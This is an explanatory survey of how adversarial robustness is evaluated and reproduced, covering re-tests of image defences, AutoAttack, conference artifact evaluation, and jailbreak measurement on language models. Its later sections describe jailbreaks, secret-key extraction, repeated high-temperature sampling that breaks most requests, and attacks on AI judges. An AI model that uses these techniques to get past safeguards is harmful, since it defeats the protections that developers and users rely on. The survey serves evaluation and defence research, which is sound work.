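Most of the designers whose work Tramèr and colleagues examined had gone further and attacked their own defences directly. Of the thirteen defences, three combined several networks and four tried to detect adversarial inputs, one of them in speech recordings. Three altered the picture before classifying it, and three changed the network's design or the loss used in training. The five results below are all for CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255 or 0.031:

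| Defence | Designers' figure | Re-test | Main changes to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Averaged the gradient over 20,000 nearby points at each step |
| Error Correcting Codes | 57% | Under 5% | Removed an unstable calculation, aimed at nine labels in turn, used five starts and counted a success at any step |
| Mixup Inference | About 57% | 43.9% | Attacked the complete defence, including its random mixing of pictures |
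| ME-Net, with adversarial training | About 50% | 32% | Averaged the gradient over 40 random draws |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training | 55% | 37% | Aimed at each wrong label in turn |

Some of the original evaluations included many attacks but were not thorough. Ensemble Diversity's designers used three that were nearly identical, so if one failed, the others were likely to fail too. Other designers took an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence and reused it without working out how to change it for the new one. The tests of k-Winners Take All ran for only 20 to 40 steps without restarts, which may have been too short. The attack that finally broke that defence needed about two million gradient calculations per image.

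The Error Correcting Codes paper reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, a clear warning sign because an attacker can turn every picture grey at that setting. The defence's designers saw accuracy fall steeply as ε grew and took this as evidence against gradient masking. The problem was in their code, which applied a chain of exponentials and logarithms that was very sensitive to rounding. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary operations and changed the loss, which brought accuracy below 20% before they tried anything else.

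Other papers described their attacks unclearly. The main text of the Mixup Inference paper described an attack that averages several finished adversarial examples, while the appendix described one that averages gradients during the search. The code showed that the designers had used the first attack, which is weaker because averaging the results of several failed attacks seldom produces a successful one.

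A detector called Turning a Weakness into a Strength shows that even the name of a standard attack can be ambiguous. Its designers reported that PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with another loss, a gap that Tramèr and colleagues found suspiciously large. The released code omitted the sign function, which makes every step the same size. Without it, the step depends on the size of the gradient. The cross-entropy gradient can be as large as 1 when the network is undecided and 0.00001 or less when it is confident, so the attack barely changes the input. The paper never defined PGD, and the designers later said they had left the sign out on purpose.

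Tramèr and colleagues found that some robustness remained after their best attacks on Asymmetrical Adversarial Training. When they doubled the number of steps and used ten restarts, accuracy fell by only one more point, which they took as one reason to believe that the remaining robustness was real. They did not conclude that the ideas behind the defences they attacked were worthless.

### How AutoAttack removes most of the choices

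Croce and Hein observed that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could get their evaluations wrong. They blamed the lack of a test that works without retuning for each defence, and built AutoAttack to provide one.

Its core is Auto-PGD (APGD), which sets its step size automatically. The first step is 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range. APGD then checks its progress at fixed points. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, APGD halves the step size and continues from the best picture found so far. It does the same if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size did not change at that check. The search therefore covers a wide area at first and later stays close to the best picture found. Each move also includes a quarter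 of the previous one, which keeps the search from changing direction too abruptly.

AutoAttack runs four attacks with settings that stay the same for every network and data set:

- APGD with cross-entropy looks for any wrong label.
- APGD with DLR aims at nine wrong labels, one after another.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that makes the network give a wrong answer. It also aims at nine labels, and it can work on some networks with masked gradients.
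- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the network's scores, without gradients, and may query the network 5,000 times per picture.

The first three attacks take 100 steps per run. A picture counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Using several attacks matters because each one fails badly on some defences. On k-Winners Take All, FAB left accuracy at 79.28%, while Square Attack alone reduced it to 20.44% and the four together reduced it to 18.50%.

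Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one network, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which the network's designers had obtained using an attack with 180 restarts and much more computation. For Mądry and colleagues' network, AutoAttack gave 44.04%, compared with the published 47.04%, so adversarial training again remained fairly effective.

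Researchers still have to record which version of a standard attack they used. For defences with random components, Croce and Hein left out FAB, averaged 20 gradients at each step and gave Square Attack only 1,000 iterations. Their paper is also inconsistent about restarts, with five for each of the first three attacks in the introduction but none for APGD with cross-entropy in the detailed description. Readers need the released code to find out which is right.

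### Why a standard attack is only a minimum

The *RobustBench* leaderboard uses AutoAttack to score every network. Bunzel calls the leaderboard the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness. Entries in the same category share the test data, perturbation limit, attack and attack settings, so a difference in score can't come from one designer choosing a step size that weakens the attack. *RobustBench* also includes a library of trained networks, used with their designers' permission.

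By 2022 the leaderboard covered more than 120 defence models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). It lists the lowest accuracy anyone has measured for each model (the "best known" accuracy) beside the AutoAttack score, because another attack may reduce accuracy further.

That second figure is needed because of the main objection to standard attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have been enough for all thirteen defences, and concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". The results for k-Winners Take All support this conclusion. AutoAttack left 18.50% accuracy and their own attack left 0.16%, although the two teams may have tested different trained networks. But automation would have been enough for a defence that replaces cross-entropy in training. Tramèr and colleagues designed a special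 attack that brought its accuracy below 0.5%, while unmodified AutoAttack reduced a network with the same defence to 0.00%.

Croce and Hein say that AutoAttack is not "the ultimate adversarial attack" and should be the minimal test for any new defence, which is compatible with what Tramèr and colleagues found. AutoAttack can prove that a defence is weak, but because it runs only four attacks, a defence that scores well may still be vulnerable to others.

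A high score means even less if the designers repeatedly adjusted the defence to raise it. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to the test data in ordinary machine learning, which researchers should keep separate from the data they use to develop a model. If the designers change the defence after this attack, they need a new attack that accounts for the change.

Research on language-model defences has had the same problem. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues published *The Attacker Moves Second*, a re-test of twelve recent defences using attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences failed most of the time, although most of their designers had reported almost no successful attacks. Success rates for language models also depend on the model version and the judge, but the main weakness, already familiar from image classifiers, was that the original evaluations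 had used fixed collections of known attacks or weak searches that were not adapted to the defence.

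## Artifact evaluation at conferences and how many published experiments run

Tramèr and colleagues could expose the weak attack used to test Ensemble Diversity because the defense's designers had supplied working code and trained networks. Peer reviewers have often had only the paper. Since 2017, more and more security conferences have set up artifact evaluation committees, groups of researchers who test the code, data and instructions that accompany a paper. Several teams have also tested published artifacts and counted how many still run. Most of these counts cover all machine learning at security conferences, all security research or AI in general, so they are only indirect evidence about adversarial work.

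### What the badges certify

A committee usually starts work after the conference has accepted a paper, and it has no influence on that decision. Its members follow the authors' instructions and award badges according to how far they get. The ACM's definitions, which many security conferences use in some form, come to this:

- **Available:** the artifact is in a public archive. Nobody needs to have run it.
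- **Functional:** the artifact is documented, complete and relevant to the paper, and its software runs and produces results.
- **Reproduced:** people other than the authors have obtained the paper's main results, using at least some of the authors' material.

Even the "reproduced" badge is no evidence that the experiment was well designed. For a defence, it confirms only the result measured under one attack. A committee that ran the original code for Ensemble Diversity could presumably have awarded all three badges even though the attack was weak.

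The committee may also have repeated only part of the experiment. *SoK: Towards a Unified Approach of Applied Replicability for Computer Security* (2025) offers a way to describe which part by dividing an experiment into a problem, a domain (the setting, such as the web in 2021), a method, data and an analysis. A second team can keep or change each of the five, which gives 32 combinations. The paper draws these as a branching diagram called the Tree of Validity. Keeping all five is reproduction in the strict sense, and the other branches cover the many things people call replication. In these terms, Tramèr and colleagues kept Ensemble Diversity's problem, data and analysis and changed the method of attack.

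The paper applies the scheme to two projects that won USENIX Security's award for distinguished artifacts. XCHECK detects sabotage in 3D-printed medical devices by scanning them. The committee gave it the "reproduced" badge after analysing the project's stored CT scans, because repeating the full experiment would have required a 3D printer and a CT scanner. The other project trained a classifier on cookies collected from websites in 2021. By January 2025, 1,032 of the 6,940 web addresses in its artifact no longer worked, so researchers cannot collect the same data again, though they can still retrain the classifier on the stored data.

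Adversarial experiments can also be partly reproduced. A committee that attacks the authors' trained network checks the attack and the reported accuracy. It would have to train another network to check whether the published training method produces a robust one.

### Who evaluates artifacts, and what the rules are for 2026 and 2027

The first artifact evaluation committees in security research were set up in 2017 by WiSec, a conference on wireless and mobile security, and ACSAC, a conference on applied security. *Well, It Worked on My Computer* (Olszewski, 2024), a talk on reproducibility in security research, lists later committees at the workshop WOOT (2019), USENIX Security (2020), CCS (2023) and NDSS (2025). It has a question mark beside IEEE S&P, the last of the four leading security conferences to set up a committee, which has one for 2026.

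Authors submitted 40 artifacts for evaluation at USENIX Security in 2020, and 38 passed. In 2022, the first year with three separate badges, they submitted 114. The committee judged 107 available, 98 functional and 65 reproduced. The artifacts came from papers on every kind of security research.

USENIX Security has since made sharing compulsory, starting with its 2025 conference (*Artifact Evaluation*). USENIX's *Badges* requires a permanent public archive with a stable reference, so a GitHub page, which its owner can change or delete, no longer suffices. For 2026, USENIX also wants artifacts to be available during review, unless an "Open Science" appendix explains why they can't be. After acceptance, a check that the artifact is available is mandatory, and a check that it works and yields the results is optional (*Submission instructions*). The conference rejects papers whose authors do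 not share their artifacts ["without a satisfactory reason"](), and *Ethics and open science policy* extends this to conditionally accepted papers. USENIX's preliminary call for 2027 again requires the appendix and sets a separate deadline for the artifacts.

IEEE S&P, NDSS and CCS ask for less than USENIX Security. For its 2026 conference, IEEE S&P "strongly encourages" authors to share artifacts for accepted papers, and NDSS makes sharing optional. The CCS 2026 paper template includes an Open Science appendix. Even at USENIX Security, authors may decline to have anyone run their files, though they must let the committee confirm that the files exist.

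Much adversarial research appears at machine-learning conferences such as ICLR, and the large ones have relied mainly on checklists. At NeurIPS, authors answer questions about their own paper, such as whether they have shared code and data and stated their hyperparameters (the settings a researcher chooses for a model or its training). Authors can complete the checklist without anyone else running the code. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) reviewed the 2023 NeurIPS checklist and two others from 2024, and found that they include requests for code and data but don't require either for publication. Earlier research that they cite found that code sharing became more common after NeurIPS and ICML introduced checklists.

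### A survey of 744 papers

The largest re-run of machine-learning artifacts from security conferences is the 2023 survey by Olszewski and colleagues, which took about eight person-years. They collected papers from USENIX Security, CCS, NDSS and IEEE S&P from 2013 to 2022, including only those whose authors trained a model and reported a new performance figure for it. The 744 papers cover password guessing and malware detection as well as attacks on models. A paper that only attacked a network someone else had trained would probably not have qualified.

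Two people first read each paper to see what it disclosed:

| What the paper provided | Papers | Share of 744 |
|---|---|---|
| Full description of hyperparameters | 312 | 42% |
| Partial description of hyperparameters | 165 | 22% |
| No description of hyperparameters | 267 | 36% |
| Full description of training | 410 | 55% |
| Partial description of training | 166 | 22% |
| No description of training | 168 | 23% |
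| Code that the team could obtain | 298 | 40% |

A description of training counted as partial if, for example, it omitted the number of passes through the data. About 36% of the papers (269) used data that their authors had collected but not made available, and 243 of these gave no reason. A few papers promised code that had not appeared years later, or linked to an empty repository.

The team then tried to run the 298 artifacts but could not get 56% of them to run. Another 20% ran and gave the claimed results, and 4% ran and gave different ones. The rest, about a fifth, started but lacked files, settings or outputs that the team needed for a comparison. In all, the team reproduced the published results of 59 of the 744 papers, or 8%.

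### How the survey's rules shaped its figures

Olszewski and colleagues spent at most one hour setting up and debugging each artifact. They stopped training any model after ten hours, whatever the authors recommended. A result counted as reproduced if it came within 5% of the claimed figure. When attempts at the same artifact differed, they recorded the most favourable outcome.

The 5% tolerance is ambiguous. For Mądry and colleagues' 45.8% robust accuracy, it would allow 43.5% to 48.1% if it means 5% of the figure, or 40.8% to 50.8% if it means five percentage points. On the second reading, someone who mistakenly ran seven steps of PGD instead of twenty and got 50.0% would count as having reproduced the result, so a margin that is reasonable for an ordinary classifier can hide a weak attack.

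The tolerance and the ten-hour limit probably made little difference to the totals, because only 11 artifacts ran and gave a different result. The one-hour limit matters much more. A researcher who needs a particular defence may spend a week on it and succeed where the survey team gave up, so the 56% is the share of artifacts that fail when someone new to them spends at most an hour on them, not the share of papers whose results are false.

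The most common obstacle was third-party software. Authors often did not record which versions of the libraries they had used, and current versions did not work with their code. Some artifacts from as late as 2022 needed version 1 of the machine-learning library TensorFlow. The standard Python installer no longer supplied that version, so the team had to build it from source.

Other artifacts were incomplete. Some programs called functions from files that the authors had not uploaded, or tried to load trained models that nobody could find. One artifact included the data, the functions and an outline of the experiment, but the reader had to write the script. For another, the team would have needed a $1,000 oscilloscope to collect the missing data.

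Instructions were detailed for 57% of the artifacts and absent for 13%. One artifact had more than 70 files with no explanation, and its main program was commented out, so it did nothing. Many authors published a demonstration or a tool rather than code meant to reproduce the paper. One program, from a paper that claimed a performance gain, printed only "DONE!", with no performance measurements.

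Just 17% of the artifacts included a trained model. For research on defences this may be the most damaging omission.

### Whether the committees made a difference

Olszewski and colleagues also tested whether code had become more widely available since 2020, when USENIX Security set up its committee. They used a permutation test to compare the yearly shares of papers with code before 2020 with those from 2020 onwards. The test shuffled the years between the two groups many times, and 6.8% of the shuffles produced a larger difference than the real one (p = 0.068). The researchers accepted the hypothesis of no difference and wrote that the committees "have yet to achieve their intended goals".

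That conclusion doesn't follow from a p-value of 0.068, which means the data are compatible with no effect but may be just as compatible with a large one. In his 2024 talk, Olszewski said, more carefully, that the team had failed to reject the hypothesis.

The test also had little power to detect an effect. It seems to have used one share for each of the ten years, with three years in the later group. There are 120 ways to choose three years out of ten, and p = 0.068 corresponds to about eight of them doing at least as well as the real grouping. Even if 2020, 2021 and 2022 had been the three best years of the decade, the usual way of counting would have given p = 1/120, or about 0.008. The team had said it would treat only values below 0.005 as beginning to show significance, so if this reading of the test is right, no outcome could have met that standard.

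The test was also a poor measure of what committees do. The yearly shares of papers with available code included papers from CCS, NDSS and IEEE S&P, which had no committee in those years. The test also didn't measure whether the code worked, which a committee can check. Even a lower p-value would not have shown that the committee was the cause, because researchers may have been sharing more code for other reasons.

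At USENIX Security, artifacts submitted to the evaluation committee ran more often than those that were not. This is weak evidence that evaluation helps, since authors with working code have more reason to submit it.

*Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, covers all 2,009 papers published at four conferences from 2013 to 2023. WiSec and ACSAC had artifact evaluation committees from 2017, while AsiaCCS and EuroS&P had none. The papers span all of security research, and 579 of them came with artifacts. About 35% of the artifacts ran. Only 78 papers, or 3.9% of the total, had an artifact that ran and was built to regenerate the paper's results.

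Those totals cover a period of rapid improvement. In 2013, 3% of the papers had code and fewer than 1% had code that ran. By 2023, 50% had code and 21% had code that ran.

At ACSAC, artifacts the committee had evaluated were more likely to run than the others, by between 7 and 54 percentage points (95% confidence interval). At WiSec, the interval for the same difference included zero, ranging from −18 to 27 points. The follow-up attributes the contrast to the conferences' evaluation procedures. ACSAC's evaluators discuss the artifact with its authors for a month, and the authors can fix problems as they come up, while WiSec's authors submit once and receive a verdict.

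The explanation is plausible and useful to any conference that wants working code, but the figures don't establish that ACSAC's committee did better than WiSec's. By a rough calculation from the two intervals, the effects differ by 26 points, plus or minus about 33. The follow-up also mentions that ACSAC was growing and may have had more money and staff for the work.

### How long a badge stays true

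An artifact badge records what the evaluators managed to do at the time. For their 2023 survey, Olszewski and colleagues followed the instructions for 19 machine-learning artifacts that the USENIX Security committee had assessed in 2022, and agreed with the committee's badges for 15. In most of the other four cases, software packages had changed or the committee had had access to data that the public did not.

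The follow-up examined 22 artifacts with the "reproduced" badge from ACSAC and WiSec. About two thirds still ran, some after small repairs. One paper held all three badges, although the only material online produced supplementary figures unrelated to its main claims. Another had the "available" badge but an empty repository. The team also fully reproduced some results for which the committee had certified only that the code worked, and suspects that the authors had not applied for the higher badge.

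In *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026) tried to reuse 97 artifacts that had earned the highest badge at ACSAC or the privacy-technology conference PETS in 2020 or a recent year. About 12% could not be found or were missing key parts. Of the complete artifacts, 27% needed resources that may be hard to obtain, and 22% did not run within an hour. They could reuse the remaining 43, or 44% of the 97.

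Coincidentally, 44% of the machine-learning artifacts in the 2023 survey also ran, though most of those surveyed had no badge. The two figures suggest that artifacts need durable packaging even when a committee has approved them. They don't show that badges are worthless, because the artifacts differ in subject and age and the teams applied different tests. In the position paper *Living Artifacts Enabling Vertical Progress in Cybersecurity Research*, Mirkovic and Balenson (2026) argue that evaluation has increased the availability and quality of artifacts but not yet their reuse. They want artifacts that run on public research computers and that other teams can extend.

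### What helps a second team succeed

Gundersen and colleagues allowed far more time for each paper, up to 40 hours. They chose 30 of the most cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016 and excluded eight that required unavailable data or special hardware, leaving 22. None of this work was specific to adversarial research.

Seven of the 22 papers came with both code and data, and the team reproduced five of them fully and one partly. For the other 15, the team had only data and had to write the code themselves; they reproduced one fully and four partly. A paper could count as partly reproduced if a single experiment out of many led to the same conclusion.

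The success rates, 86% (six out of seven) and 33% (five out of fifteen), are far apart, but the samples are tiny, and a standard exact test gives p = 0.06. Olszewski and colleagues concluded from almost the same value that committees had made no difference, while Gundersen and colleagues report that sharing code and data improves the chances "immensely". Neither number justifies so firm a conclusion. The case for sharing code is still the stronger of the two, because sharing should help by leaving the second team less to guess.

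Poorly documented or incomplete code did not prevent the team from reproducing a paper, as long as they could read the code, but problems with data did. Five papers described a dataset that did not match the one online, and four did not explain how the data was divided into training and test sets. The team reproduced none of these papers. Yet they succeeded, at least partly, with most of the six papers that left out hyperparameters or other settings.

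Despite this result, adversarial machine-learning researchers should still report an attack's settings. Gundersen and colleagues looked for 20 kinds of problem in only 22 papers, so some of the patterns may be due to chance. They also counted a paper as reproduced if its conclusions held, even when the numbers differed. Increasing the step size alone nearly halved Ensemble Diversity's measured accuracy, so a team that had to guess this setting could have reached a different conclusion about the defence. Data may also cause fewer problems in adversarial research, because so many papers use the same public test images.

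### How many adversarial defences still run

Moulton, McCully and Hastings (2024) describe in *Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis* how they tried to repeat published results on certified robustness with VeriGauge, the toolkit that the original researchers had released. The software was too old for their graphics card and would not install under current versions of Python. They fixed one package by hand, installed an outdated Python, and obtained an older computer with the same model of graphics card as in the original experiments. The program then ran out of memory, and when they gave it more, it tried to allocate 18.5 gigabytes on a card with 8 gigabytes of memory.

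In the end, 16 tests ran more or less successfully. Moulton and colleagues examined one of them closely and compared five accuracy figures with the published ones. Three matched to within a percentage point. The other two were 78.00% instead of 83.27% and 28.00% instead of 35.87%. The researchers call some of the differences "quite profound".

That judgement may be too harsh. All five of their figures are whole percentages, which is consistent with testing 100 pictures each time. With so few pictures, sampling error alone would move a result near 36% by up to about nine points either way, and one near 83% by up to about seven. The installation trouble is well documented, but the small sample alone may explain the discrepancies.

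Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) made the broadest count for *AutoAdvExBench*, which tests whether language models can attack defences without human help. They needed a large set of working defences, so they started with 612,495 papers from a preprint server and used automatic filters to find 1,652 that might propose a defence against adversarial examples. From those with a link to public code, they picked 211 by hand, leaving out close variants of the same idea.

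Carlini and colleagues then tried to run the code. After a few hours' work on each, they had working versions of the defences from 46 papers, or 22%. The usual obstacles were outdated libraries and missing instructions for installing the software or training a new model. They stress that they are not claiming the other papers are wrong, since in many cases they failed to assemble the right software.

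The 22% can't be reliably compared with the 44% of artifacts that ran in the 2023 survey. Carlini and colleagues chose their 211 papers for variety, not at random, and set no fixed time limit or tolerance. They also counted working versions written by third parties, which makes the result look better than it would with the original code alone. Even so, several researchers who had spent years breaking defences could not get most of the 211 defences running in a few hours. The other 165 may be strong or weak, and testing them with attacks would first require repairing the code or rebuilding it from the paper.

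## Experiments on language models: versions, sampling and judges

Much adversarial research moved to large language models from 2023, and these experiments are harder to reproduce than attacks on image classifiers. A second team that gets an old classifier running can attack exactly the network that its designers tested, and every answer is either the correct label or a wrong one. Many language models run only on their developers' computers, and the developers can change them without notice. Language models also generate text partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Because the output is text rather than a label, a judge then has to decide whether the attack worked.

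Most of the attacks below are jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Gradient-based jailbreaks have settings much like those of image attacks, but the model's version, the number of attempts and the judge can change the result even when the attack stays the same.

### One name, several models

Over time, a provider may use one general name, such as GPT-4o, for several snapshots, which are dated versions of a hosted model that each stay fixed. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, object that providers update many influential models silently, which leaves researchers unsure what they are testing. Providers can also add filters around a model. Schwinn and colleagues recall that in 2023 attack texts developed on open models also worked on the largest proprietary ones, but some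 of those models resisted them soon afterwards. Outsiders still can't tell whether those models became more robust or their providers merely hid the weakness.

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) examined all the papers they could find that depended on a language model at eight leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these 72 papers, 53 (73.6%) gave too little detail to identify the model precisely, and another nine had this problem in part. None of the papers discussed it.

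That figure covers more than adversarial research. Of the 72 papers, 38 study the security or safety of language models, and the other 34 use models for tasks such as finding faults in software. Even if all 34 lacked the necessary details, at least 19 of the 38 must have lacked them too.

To see how much the version matters, Evertz and colleagues gave models a key and told them to keep it secret. They made 1,000 attempts to extract the key, spread evenly over 16 types of attack. An attempt succeeded if the key appeared in the reply, so they didn't need a judge. The November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.63% of attempts, and the January 2024 snapshot in 16.11%. A paper that named only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could have reported either rate.

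### Could the gap be chance?

With 1,000 independent attempts, the 95% margin of error is about ±1.3 percentage points for the first rate, ±2.3 for the second and ±2.6 for the difference between them. The observed difference is 11.5 points, far too large to be due to chance.

Most of the other snapshots differ only within sampling error. GPT-4's two snapshots scored 9.56% and 8.05%, and GPT-4 Turbo's three scored between 1.81% and 2.31%. GPT-4o's first snapshot scored 1.01% and the next two scored 0.10% and 0.20%, or roughly ten successes against one and two. Evertz and colleagues call the differences among these models "smaller but still notable", but the numbers support that description for GPT-4o at most.

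The 1,000 attempts were not independent, however. Each attack type accounts for about 62 of them, and attempts of the same type tend to succeed or fail together. Two attack types could produce the whole gap if they never worked on the older snapshot and nearly always worked on the newer one. The snapshots would still differ in their resistance to those two attacks, but the gap would be little evidence of how they differ in resistance to others.

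Statisticians allow for such clusters by multiplying the variance by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of attempts in a cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between attempts in the same cluster. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the margin of error for the difference grows from 2.6 points to about 7, and the gap is still convincing. If $\rho$ is 0.3, the margin is almost 12 points and the gap no longer exceeds it. The real margin is probably smaller than this calculation gives, because both snapshots faced the same 16 attack types.

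In *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) dealt with a similar problem by resampling. They had tested the same 100 harmful requests under many attacks. To estimate their error, they drew 100 of these requests at random, allowing repeats, and kept all the results for each request together. They repeated this 10,000 times and reported the range containing the middle 95% of the outcomes. Researchers could resample whole attack types in the same way, although 16 types would give only a rough estimate.

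### What quantization changes

Anyone can download an open model, but its files also come in variants that share a name. The variants often differ in quantization, which stores the model's weights at lower precision to save memory. At 4 bits, for example, each stored weight can take only 16 different values. Evertz and colleagues repeated the secret-key test on quantized models obtained through Ollama and TheBloke, which they describe as two inference engines (programs that run a model). Each figure is the share of attempts that extracted the key:

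| Precision | CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | Llama 2 7B, Ollama | Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit | 69.52% | 67.35% | 1.61% | 13.88% | 32.33% |
| 3-bit | 40.95% | 70.41% | 8.05% | 17.35% | 22.59% |
| 4-bit | 15.49% | 58.16% | 4.02% | 29.59% | 16.87% |
| 5-bit | 18.61% | 62.24% | 6.04% | 25.51% | 18.37% |
| 6-bit | 15.69% | 61.22% | 6.64% | 7.24% | 11.35% |
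| 8-bit | 14.29% | 63.27% | 5.73% | 6.64% | 10.04% |
| Not quantized | 18.21% | 19.39% | 6.14% | 11.22% | 21.18% |

Evertz and colleagues observe that heavily quantized models appear more vulnerable. CodeLlama and Llama 3.1 fit that pattern, but the 2-bit version of Llama 2 from Ollama leaked the key less often than any other model in the table. Quantization may have damaged it too much to carry out the attacker's instructions.

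The source of the model files could matter more than the number of bits. At 8 bits, CodeLlama leaked the key in 14.29% of attempts with Ollama's files and 63.27% with TheBloke's. Quantization to 8 bits usually changes a model very little, so rounding probably doesn't explain the 49-point gap. Schwinn and colleagues list other details that can depend on the software library and its version, any of which might be responsible. These include how the library splits text into tokens and the chat template, which marks where the system's instructions, the user's message and the model's reply begin.

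Some of the tests in the table also appear to have been smaller than stated. All seven figures for CodeLlama from TheBloke, and four of the seven for Llama 2, match fractions with a denominator of 98, rounded to two decimal places, so they probably come from about 100 attempts each rather than 1,000. A gap of 49 points would still exceed the larger margin of error, but several of the smaller differences in those columns would not.

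### One attempt or many

An attacker whose request fails can simply send it again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^k$, and the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

An event with a 5% chance of happening on each attempt has a 40% chance of happening at least once in ten independent attempts. By the same formula, the two GPT-3.5 Turbo rates of 4.63% and 16.11% would become 38% and 83%.

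Those last two figures assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is rarely true. Suppose a model always answers five of 100 harmful requests and never answers the other 95. The success rate is 5% whether researchers try each request once or ten times. Researchers therefore have to apply the formula to each request separately and then average the results. Applying it to the overall average gives a result that is either the same or too high.

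Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which two jailbreaks got very different numbers of attempts. Generation Exploitation, which varies how a model samples its words, had a reported success rate of 89% on a version of Llama 2, compared with 31% for a rival method called GCG. Generation Exploitation collected 392 replies to each request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge, while GCG collected only one reply. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392, so the comparison can't establish which method is better.

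Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether the sampling settings themselves made Llama 2 less safe. One of these settings is temperature, which controls how readily a model picks less likely words. For most temperatures, about 20% of single replies were successful attacks. When the researchers counted a request as broken if any of 49 replies succeeded, the success rate rose with the temperature. Higher temperatures made some requests less likely to succeed, but they also gave many requests that had almost no chance of success a small one, and 49 attempts were often enough for at least one to succeed.

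Repeating a plain request many times can work about as well as an elaborate jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreaks on the same model, the best reached 88% and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Even so, anyone who reports the best of 50 attempts with a new jailbreak should also report the best of 50 without it.

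### How the judge changes the rate

Early jailbreak studies judged a model's reply by searching it for set phrases, such as the opening words of a refusal. Most later studies ask another language model to judge the reply. Rando and colleagues complain that many of these judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless, and cite StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark by Souly and colleagues, in support. The choice of judge also needs testing, and JailbreakBench, another 2024 benchmark, tried six judges by Hong and colleagues' count.

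Hong and colleagues show how much a judge's verdicts can depend on the text it is given. They judged saved replies from the open model Qwen3-8B to ABJAttack, a jailbreak in which an assistant model writes a role description based on the harmful request. The first judge, taken from the widely used benchmark HarmBench, classifies whether a reply carries out a described behaviour. They gave it the attacker's full prompt as the description in one round and the original harmful request in another. They gave a second judge only the reply.

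| Assistant that wrote the attack | HarmBench judge, attack prompt | HarmBench judge, original request | Second judge, reply only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.8% | 6.2% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 94.0% | 10.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0% | 3.0% | 27.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 89.0% | 18.0% | 61.0% |

The replies in each row are identical, but the success rate changes by 71 to 87 points depending on the text given to the HarmBench judge. If the judge is given the attack prompt, it may label a harmless reply harmful because of the attacker's wording. If it is given the original request, it may miss a harmful reply that answers the rewritten version. Hong and colleagues had no human verdicts for comparison, so nobody knows which column is closest to the truth. The rates differ between rows too, so researchers also have to report which assistant model helped write the attack.

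The choice of judge can change whether a defence seems to work. Hong and colleagues tested a defence called RPO, which adds an optimised safety text to the prompt. With their main judge, RPO raised the attack success rate by 3.2 points. With the HarmBench judge, the rate fell by 0.8 points, which is within the margin of error, and with a simple check for refusal phrases it fell by 2.0 points.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

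Chouldechova and colleagues put the effect into a formula. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The average measured rate is

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In their example, half the attacks on each of two models actually succeed, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but it reports a success rate of 60% for one model and 46% for the other. These figures imply that the judge recognises 90% of the successes on the first model and wrongly flags 30% of the failures, compared with 76% and 16% on the second. Equal overall accuracy is therefore not enough to make the two reported rates comparable.

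False alarms matter most when attacks rarely succeed. If the true success rate is 2% and a judge recognises 90% of successes (its true positive rate, TPR) but also flags 5% of harmless replies (its false positive rate, FPR), the measured success rate will be 6.7%. A researcher who knows both the TPR and the FPR can recover the true rate by subtracting FPR from the measured rate and dividing the result by TPR − FPR. Estimating the two rates requires labelling a sample of replies by hand.

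A judge's error rates can change with the model and the attack, so one sample may not be enough to estimate them. An earlier study found that two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's ways of responding safely for harm, but rarely made that mistake with other models. *A Coin Flip for Safety (2026)* reports that judges that do well on ordinary test data can fail on replies to adversarial prompts, and that their accuracy depends heavily on the combination of attack and model. It also found that judges were much less accurate on some harmful requests than on others, and suggests that benchmarks leave out the requests on which judges are least reliable.

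Attackers can also target the judge itself. A judge's resistance depends greatly on its instructions and underlying model, according to *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?) (2025)*. Rando and colleagues describe a less obvious problem that arises when a defence filters replies with a model similar to the judge. The filter removes whatever the judge would have flagged, so the defence may get a nearly perfect score while harmful replies that both models miss still reach the user.

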